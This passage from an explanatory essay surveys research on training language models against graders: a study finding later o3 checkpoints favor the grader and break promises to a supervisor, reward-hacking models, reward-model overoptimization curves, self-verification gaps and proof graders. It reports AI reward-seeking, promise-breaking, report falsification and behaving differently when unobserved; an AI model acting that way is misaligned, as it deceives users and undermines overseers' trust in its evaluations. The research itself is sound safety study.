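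They applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later versions favored the grader more than earlier ones did when it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. When the documents described a conflict between two of those other parties, the versions differed comparatively little in which one they favored. The trend toward the grader was strong on short Python tasks but mixed on some others.

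### Promises and the grader

Another experiment tested honesty instead of code style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then needed that tool to finish its task. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other set, the grader rewarded honesty, while leadership wanted the task finished at any cost. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

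| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Before it saw any documents, the late version already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate, so learning that the grader rewarded finished tasks didn't make it more dishonest. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty made it keep its promise, even though the leadership in the same documents asked for the opposite. A second test, in which the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying a report, showed a similar difference between the early and late versions.

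The model's comments about graders would have been a poor guide to this change. On tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, both versions discussed the grader at similar rates, in 30% to 32% of their transcripts. In one case, a user asked for a random odd number, and the model answered 4 after a stray block of data suggested that a grader rewarded even numbers.

### How far the result reaches

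To check their method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b: one to please users, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified all three correctly. But on three other tests, the version trained to please users appeared to lean slightly towards the grader. They attribute this mainly to weak training, and that version did lean more towards users than the original model. Still, small differences in the method's results are hard to interpret.

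Results from models trained to reward-hack tie reward hacking to reward-seeking more directly than the o3 results do. Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had independently trained two such models. On one style choice, the average grader gap rose from 33 to 86 points for the one based on gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 for the one based on Kimi K2.5, which had learned to hack less thoroughly. The o3 trend comes from a single run and doesn't separate the effect of gameable tests from that of reinforcement learning in general, which rewards a model for attending to the verifier's criteria even when the verifier is perfect.

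The trend doesn't appear in every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports that the effect did not replicate on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RLVR. The study was one person's course project, but it is evidence that RLVR doesn't automatically produce reward-seeking. Olmo's training may have been too short or too narrow, or its graders too hard to exploit, and the null result doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

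If reward-seeking takes hold, it could be hard to remove. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the o3 study by the same researchers, explains that penalizing bad behavior may only teach the model what the grader now penalizes. Good scores on a safety test would then be weak evidence of how the model acts when it thinks nobody is grading. The researchers therefore recommend testing versions saved during training, as they did with o3, instead of waiting for the finished model.

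### Why varied training may favor reward-seeking

One hypothesis is that more varied training tasks make a model more likely to learn to work out what the grader rewards, rather than a good method for each kind of task. Suppose a run has enough compute for 10,000 outputs. If they are split evenly across 10 kinds of task, each kind gets 1,000 outputs, which may be enough to learn a good method for it. If they are split across 1,000 kinds, each gets only 10. Working out what the grader rewards helps on every kind of task, so the model can practice it on all 10,000 outputs in both cases.

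The essay *Physics of RL* develops this argument with a mathematical toy model. Each output either includes reasoning about the reward, called reward-seeking here, or doesn't. The AI has a separate skill level for each approach, which improves with use, and progress on one task partly carries over to similar ones. With a single task, reward-seeking becomes dominant if it starts out more successful or improves much faster. With many tasks, it can become dominant even if the AI almost never does it at first. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the tasks must be for this to happen, and the relationship is roughly a straight line when both are on logarithmic scales.

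Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition. It quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so researchers can test arguments like this one by measurement. The team, which includes staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, checked the framework on several reinforcement learning set-ups.

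If task variety does favor reward-seeking in large production runs, there is a trade-off, because a wide mix of tasks is also one of the better ways to avoid overfitting a small pool. But variety should favor any skill that transfers well, including careful debugging, which is useful in almost every repository and requires no thought about the grader. The essay's simulations assume that reward-seeking starts with an average advantage in skill and transfers at least as well as the alternatives, although in the toy model fast learning can also make up for the lack of a head start. Tests that are easy to exploit would give reward-seeking this initial advantage, while tests that only a real repair can pass would remove much of it.

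## Loops graded by reward models and other AI judges

Test suites cannot grade summaries, advice or proofs written in ordinary prose, so the verifier for such work is usually another trained model. It may be a reward model, which learns to score answers from people's choices between pairs of them, or a language model that reads an answer and writes a verdict. These verifiers can grade almost anything, but their mistakes follow patterns, and a model that trains against them for long enough tends to learn those patterns.

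### Gold and proxy reward models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how much damage overoptimizing against a reward model does. Human judgments would have cost too much, so they treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then trained a GPT-3 model to score well on a proxy. Its gold score first rose and then fell, while its proxy score kept rising.

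They optimized in two ways. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning, here with PPO, changes the model itself. In both cases they measured how far the outputs had moved from the starting model's by

d = √KL, where KL = average of log [ p_new(y) / p_old(y) ]

The average is over the optimized model's outputs y. For best-of-n, KL equals log n − (n − 1)/n, so keeping the best of 1,000 answers gives a KL of 5.9 and a d of 2.4.

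Two simple curves fit the gold score when the starting model's score is set to zero. Their constants, α and β, depend on the proxy and the method.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gold score | d(α − βd) | d(α − β log d) |
| Slope | α − 2βd | α − β − β log d |
| Distance at the peak | α / 2β | e^(α/β − 1) |
| Gold score at the peak | α² / 4β | β · e^(α/β − 1) |
| Distance where the gain is gone | α / β | e^(α/β) |

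With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score for best-of-n peaks at d = 2.5, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 answers. By d = 5, the selected answers are no better than the starting model's. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using values of n up to 1,000, and it still fit when they tested it up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning curve can't be right very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

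Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true quality mainly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were usually better in the training pairs, for example, the proxy may keep rewarding length long after it has stopped helping. Random noise in the proxy doesn't explain the fall. If the proxy score were true quality plus independent, well-behaved noise, selecting for high scores would still raise true quality, though by less.

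Larger proxies had a smaller β, and more training data helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A penalty for drifting from the starting model stopped the optimization earlier but did not improve the gold score at a given distance. DeepSeek also relied on stopping early when it trained R1 on helpfulness and safety rewards.

Retraining the proxy on fresh outputs is more promising. If α and β stay constant and distances add up, k rounds, each with a new proxy, change the reinforcement learning curve to d(α − β log d + β log k). This curve peaks at k times the distance and k times the height of the original. That surely can't hold for large k, and Gao and colleagues expect the formula to break down at some point.

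### What later work has changed

Some newer methods skip the reward model. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, trains a model on pairs of answers, making the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, relative to a reference copy of the model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the overoptimization curve from reinforcement learning fits these methods too, with GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality. Correcting for answer length didn't remove the problem and may have made it worse. Training on a preference dataset can therefore lead to overoptimization even without a separate reward model.

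Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. In their theoretical model, the true quality of possible answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the gain over the starting model is at most

σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

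K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, so the data can at most identify the best of those. The best of N draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ lies about σ√(2 log N) above the mean.

In the most generous case, p = 1, the gain is at most 3.9σ with 1,000 comparisons and 5.4σ with a million, so a thousand times as much data raises the limit by less than 40%. The KL budget should also grow only with the logarithm of the data, because a larger budget brings no further gain and risks overoptimization.

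Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The rule explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. Their formula gives a limit on the gain but does not predict how far quality falls beyond it, so it complements the older curves.

Both studies use a model in place of people, so neither captures any difference between what people choose and what they want. Gao and colleagues also warned that the curves might fail for models able to manipulate a reward model deliberately, which theirs were too weak to do. Some current coding agents reason about their graders, so extrapolating from GPT-3 to them is risky.

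### The generation-verification gap

Many loops have no separate reward model, and the model grades its own answers. Song and colleagues measure how much this can add. Let J(f) be the average true quality of model f's outputs, and let f[w(û_g)] be the same outputs reweighted by the scores û_g that verifier g gives them. In the simplest case the weight w is 1 for an accepted output and 0 for a rejected one. The generation-verification gap is

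gap(f, g) = J( f[w(û_g)] ) − J(f)

The gap is the quality of the outputs after filtering minus their quality before. Suppose a model answers 40% of questions correctly and accepts 90% of its correct answers and 30% of its wrong ones. Then 67% of the accepted answers are correct, and the gap is 27 points. One round of training raises quality by at least the gap minus whatever the model fails to learn from the filtered outputs. Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, which divides the gain on each question by the room left for improvement.

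In one study, models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families wrote 128 answers per question and graded each one once. The study measured the gap, which is how much a model gains from using its own grades. On GSM8K's word problems, the smallest models had no positive gap with nearly every grading method. Under some methods, the relative gap grew steadily with the logarithm of pretraining compute. On trivia questions, it was less than a point at every size tested.

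More surprisingly, Qwen2 models with up to 7 billion parameters gained nothing from checking their own sudoku solutions. A four-by-four grid is easy to check in principle, but these models couldn't do it reliably. The 72-billion-parameter version solved only 8.8% of the puzzles, and filtering its solutions with its own checks added 17 points.

When Song and colleagues repeated the loop, the gap shrank almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same speed for models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The models became more likely to succeed within a few tries but less likely to succeed within many. Song and colleagues attribute this to the model failing to recognise its rare correct answers and settling on wrong ones for some questions. Random grading errors would probably have let the loop continue for longer.

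### A model that predicts the ceiling

Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, a paper accepted at ICLR 2026, try to forecast where such a loop will stop. They use uncertainty, the average of −log p(y | x), as an inverse measure of ability. U_s is the uncertainty of a single answer from the model. U_v is the uncertainty of an answer that the model selects from N of its own, by discarding those it scores badly and keeping the one with the lowest uncertainty per token. The difference G = U_s − U_v drives the training:

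dU_s/dt = −α(kG − b)

dU_v/dt = −β(kG − b)

Here t is training time and α, β, k and b are constants, unrelated to those in Gao's curves. Since α is larger than β, the solver catches up with the verifier. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives dG/dt = −(α − β)(kG − b), so the gap decays exponentially towards b/k, which need not be zero. The solver's uncertainty ends at

U_s(∞) = U_s(0) − α/(α − β) · [ G(0) − b/k ]

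If the gap starts at 10 and ends at 2, and α is twice β, the solver's uncertainty falls by 16 and the verifier's by 8. The solver can improve by more than the original gap because the verifier improves too.

For Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, exponential curves explained more than 90% of the variation in uncertainty over ten epochs of self-training. Its accuracy on the MATH training problems rose from 30.3% to 45.1%. The curves describe one kind of run reasonably well, but an exponential with three adjustable constants will fit most smooth curves that level off. The training also lowers uncertainty directly, so uncertainty would fall even if the model were only becoming more confident in its mistakes. The measurements also come from problems the model trained on.

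Taken literally, the formula oddly implies that a solver that starts out worse ends up better, if the verifier and the four constants are held fixed. Sun and colleagues call their approach phenomenological, meaning they chose equations to match the observed behavior without deriving them from how networks learn. The ceiling is best read as an extrapolation from early epochs.

They also replaced some of the self-selected answers with answers from DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model. Final accuracy on MATH rose by a further 1.2 points for Phi-4-mini and 3.4 for a Llama model. On GSM8K, Phi-4-mini gained 0.1 points and the Llama model lost 0.8. Whether the outside answers came early or late made little difference.

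External verifiers help only if they are strong enough. *The Self-Verification Cliff* reports that GPT-5.4-mini's samples included a correct solution for 54.7% of problems, but the model picked a correct one for only 41.9%. A stronger verifier from another model family raised selection accuracy by 3.5 points, while a weaker one lowered it by 2.3 points compared with the model's own choices.

### A grader for proofs and a check on the grader

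DeepSeek left proofs out of R1-Zero's training because it had no reliable way to check them. In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), the company trained a language model to grade them. Mathematicians scored a sample of machine-written proofs on a three-point scale: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for sound logic with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for a fatal flaw. The grader lists a proof's faults and then gives a score s′. Its reward is 1 − |s′ − s|, where s is the mathematician's score.

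A grader can earn this reward by giving a bad proof the right low score, even if it invents the faults it cites. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a meta-verifier, which checks whether the cited faults exist and support the score, and multiplied the grader's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. This raised the average quality of the grader's analyses from 0.85 to 0.96 without making its scores less accurate. The meta-verifier itself measured that quality, so the improvement may be somewhat overstated.

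The next step was to train a proof writer against the grader. At first the writer tended to call its own proofs correct even when the grader easily found flaws. The final version has to assess each proof after writing it, and it earns 0.76 times the proof's score plus 0.24 times a score for the self-assessment. If the meta-verifier raises no objection to the written analysis, the rewards are:

| Grader's score for the proof | Writer's own score | Reward |
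|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Admitting a flaw always pays better than hiding it, and fixing the flaw pays best.

As the writer improves, its mistakes get harder to spot, and a fixed grader would miss more of them. Shao and colleagues kept improving the grader by using more computation to label new proofs. The grader examined each proof many times, and the meta-verifier voted on whether each reported fault was real. A proof got the lowest score that enough confirmed analyses supported, or a 1 if no fault was confirmed. Unclear cases were sent to experts or dropped from the dataset. This process entirely replaced human labelling in the last two rounds, and the researchers report that its labels agreed well with experts' judgments in spot checks.

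The finished model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the best human score was 90. Human experts graded the proofs, so these results are much stronger evidence than the scores from DeepSeek's own grader. The model produced the proofs through a search that kept a pool of candidates for each problem, checked each one 64 times and refined the best for up to 16 rounds.

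Passing 64 checks is reassuring only if one check can catch a flaw that another misses. A grader that misses a certain flaw 90% of the time, independently on each reading, would miss it all 64 times in about one in 850 cases, but a grader that never detects the flaw will pass the proof every time. Lean doesn't have this weakness, but it requires a formal proof.

### Criticism learned from reference solutions

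DeepSeek needed experts to judge the criticism as well as the proofs. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, Wu and Raghunathan (2026) get the criticism from the model itself. A model that can't find the flaw in a wrong solution can often find it when given a correct solution as well, because it then only has to compare the two. One copy of the model sees the reference solution and acts as the teacher. The student copy learns to give the same verdicts and feedback without seeing the reference solution.

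The student then works in a loop at test time. A generator writes a solution, the verifier criticises it, and the generator revises it, for up to 20 rounds. With Qwen3-8B in both roles, training the verifier raised the final success rate from 20.6% to 27.4% on mathematics problems that the model initially solved less than 20% of the time. When the verifier was untrained, its scores kept rising over the rounds but accuracy did not change, which is another case of overoptimization, here without any change to the model's parameters.

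Wu and Raghunathan also trained the generator inside this loop, starting from a version that had stopped improving under ordinary RLVR. Their headline result is a 30% relative gain beyond the plateau. On problems that the original model solved occasionally, but less than 20% of the time, first-try accuracy rose from 36.7% to 47.7% with no verifier at test time. On problems that the original model had never solved in 32 tries, it rose from 10.7% to 14.7%. Continuing ordinary RLVR for the same number of extra steps brought no gain.

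In their ablation, first-try accuracy averaged over both sets of problems rose from 23.7% to 31.2% with the trained verifier, and to 29.8% when the generator criticised itself without being shown a reference solution. About four fifths of the gain therefore came from practising revision rather than from the trained verifier. The trained verifier mattered more when the loop also ran at test time, where 20 rounds gave 43.3% with it and 39.4% without.

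The generator's reward in all these runs came from an answer key. The verifier only gave advice, so fooling it couldn't raise the generator's reward. This is probably the safest way to use a fallible judge in a loop, but it works only where answer keys exist. The evidence is also limited to one round of such training on one 8-billion-parameter model, and the plateau was measured with only one RLVR recipe, so other recipes might level off higher.

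### How close self-grading comes to an answer key

Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) removed the answer key and measured the resulting loss in performance in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, a study led by Google researchers. They used logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. If Ann says "Bob is a knave" and Bob says "We are both knights", then Ann is a knight and Bob is a knave. Puzzles with more people are harder, and each has only one solution, which a program can check.

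The model writes several answers, votes repeatedly on whether each is correct, and trains with DPO on pairs of accepted and rejected answers. The comparison runs use an oracle, here the true solution, instead of votes to judge the answers. The table shows the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B on puzzles with two to eight people. "Easy" training puzzles have two or three people, and "harder" ones have four or five.

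| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 31.0% |
| Easy, self-graded | 40.7% |
| Easy, self-graded after revision | 42.2% |
| Easy, self-graded, three rounds | 44.1% |
| Easy then harder, both self-graded | 44.8% |
| Easy, oracle | 46.6% |
| Easy with oracle, then harder self-graded | 48.0% |
| Easy self-graded, then harder with oracle | 53.3% |
| Easy then harder, both with oracle | 53.3% |

Qi and colleagues report that self-graded training falls roughly 8 to 13 points short of oracle training, but the upper figure compares one round of self-grading with two rounds of oracle training. With equal numbers of rounds, the gap is 5.9 points after one round and 8.5 after two. The true gaps may be larger, because the self-graded scores are the best from several voting thresholds.

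The order of the stages matters more than I would have guessed from the totals alone.

Self-grading on the easy puzzles, where the model already did well, didn't lower its score as long as the oracle graded the harder ones. The model needed to improve on those harder puzzles, but self-grading there helped little, adding at most 1.4 points to a model that had started with the oracle.

Gemma 3 12B improved from 47.5% to 52.8% by grading and revising its own answers, while the 1-billion-parameter version gained almost nothing. With the oracle, the 12B model reached 53.6%. Qi and colleagues describe the self-graded result as 98.5% of oracle performance, but that figure includes the accuracy the model started with. Self-grading recovered 5.3 of the 6.1 points the oracle added, or 87%. Self-grading also left success within 32 tries largely unchanged, so it mostly made the model more reliable on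 problems it could already solve.

*CoVerRL* (2026) trains the grading role directly, which Qi and colleagues did not do. It uses majority votes as rough labels to train the verifier, which then filters out answers that are popular but wrong. The model's accuracy at checking its own work rose from around 55% to over 85%, and its mathematics results beat those of other label-free methods by 4.7% to 5.9%.

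### A verifier that helps on one task and not on another

A verifier that works well on one task may not work on another. Lin (2026), in *When Good Verifiers Go Bad*, trained models that answer questions about images. For each question, the model wrote four answers, a Gemini model scored them without seeing the answer key, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers became a DPO pair. Lin tried this on MathVista, which tests mathematics with pictures, and on MMMU, which covers 30 academic subjects. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points.

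| Task and source of preferences | Questions used in training | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| MathVista, verifier | +9.6 | +8.0 |
| MMMU, verifier | +3.5 | −1.4 |
| MMMU, verifier, confident choices only | +5.9 | +1.0 |
| MMMU, true answers | +6.7 | +0.8 |

The MathVista row shows results for a single pairing of model and verifier, and the MMMU rows show averages over six pairings. A developer who looked only at the training questions would have thought the MMMU runs were working.

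The verifier's errors account for only 2.2 points of the difference between the two tasks. Most of the difference comes from how well the training questions prepare a model for new ones, since even preferences based on the true answers added just 0.8 points on held-out questions. Whether the verifier did any harm is uncertain, because the held-out set has only 200 questions and one of the six pairings, which lost 4.9 points, produced more than half of the average decline. It is safer to conclude only that the verifier stopped helping.

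Lin separates the two causes by comparing directions of change in the model's parameters. Fidelity, F, is the cosine of the angle between the update from the verifier's preferences and the update from correct preferences. Transferability, T, is the cosine of the angle between the update from correct preferences on the training questions and the same kind of update on held-out questions. If the two angles add up to less than 90°, a small step along the verifier's update must help on the held-out questions. On MathVista the angles were about 41° and 39°. In one MMMU pairing they were 68° and 72°, so the angles alone don't determine whether the step would help or hurt.

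The remedy in the third row keeps a pair only if the verifier gave the preferred answer a high absolute score. For one pairing, this raised the share of preferred answers that were correct from 41% to 64%. Choosing pairs by the difference between the two scores made the selection slightly worse, since a wrong answer can easily score well above an even worse one.

### Rubrics for open-ended work

A rubric breaks a judgment into stated levels or criteria, which gives a grader something more definite to apply than a general impression. DeepSeekMath-V2, which uses a simple three-point scale, shows that a loop can improve by training on rubric scores. But proofs are a favorable case, because mathematicians mostly agree on whether a step follows, and one fatal flaw determines the score. Readers of an essay or a business plan can disagree about the criteria themselves, and more checking won't resolve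 that disagreement.

Self-grading without such a scale has helped little with open-ended questions. Qi and colleagues had Gemma 3 4B label its own answers as correct or incorrect on 20,000 prompts, including requests for proofs and scientific explanations. The model gained 1.6 points on MATH-500 and 2.9 on word problems with tables, and lost 0.2 on GSM8K. The same method had added nearly 10 points on the logic puzzles. The researchers suspect that the model couldn't tell sound reasoning from plausible but flawed reasoning, though the change of prompts may also have contributed.

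Planting errors in correct examples is one way to train a grader on specific criteria. In *Perturb, Repair, Verify*, Huang, Du and Snoek (2026) start from a correct image caption and have a model change one object, attribute, count or relation. The same model then judges the altered caption and tries to repair it. The model's average score on four tests of matching captions to images rose from 83.2 to 86.9, but changes on broader tests were small and mixed. The method also needs a correct caption to start from, and essays have no equivalent correct version.

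Rubrics with several criteria create a further problem when developers check whether the graders still work. Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, consider a task that succeeds only if it meets two criteria, F and M, and a grader responsible for F alone. Suppose developers test this grader on the model's latest outputs by how often it scores a success above a failure. The result is

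(1 − q) · A_own + q · A_cross

where q is the share of failures that meet F and fail only on M. A_own is the grader's accuracy at ranking successes above failures of F, and A_cross is its accuracy against the other failures.

For a report that must cite real sources and also argue well, F could be the citations. Suppose a specialist judge scores 0.95 on citations but 0.5 on arguments, which it can't assess, and a generalist scores 0.75 on both. When only 20% of failures have sound citations, the specialist scores 0.86 overall and the generalist 0.75. Once the model has learned to cite properly and 90% of failures have sound citations but bad arguments, the specialist's score drops to 0.55 while the generalist's stays at 0.75. Developers who go by the test will then replace the specialist with the generalist, which is worse at checking citations.

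In an experiment with heart recordings, Cieślak and Łubiński found that acting on such a test could make the grader worse at judging the criterion being tested and increase violations later. Keeping enough failures of that criterion in the test set, even after the model had stopped producing them, prevented the damage.
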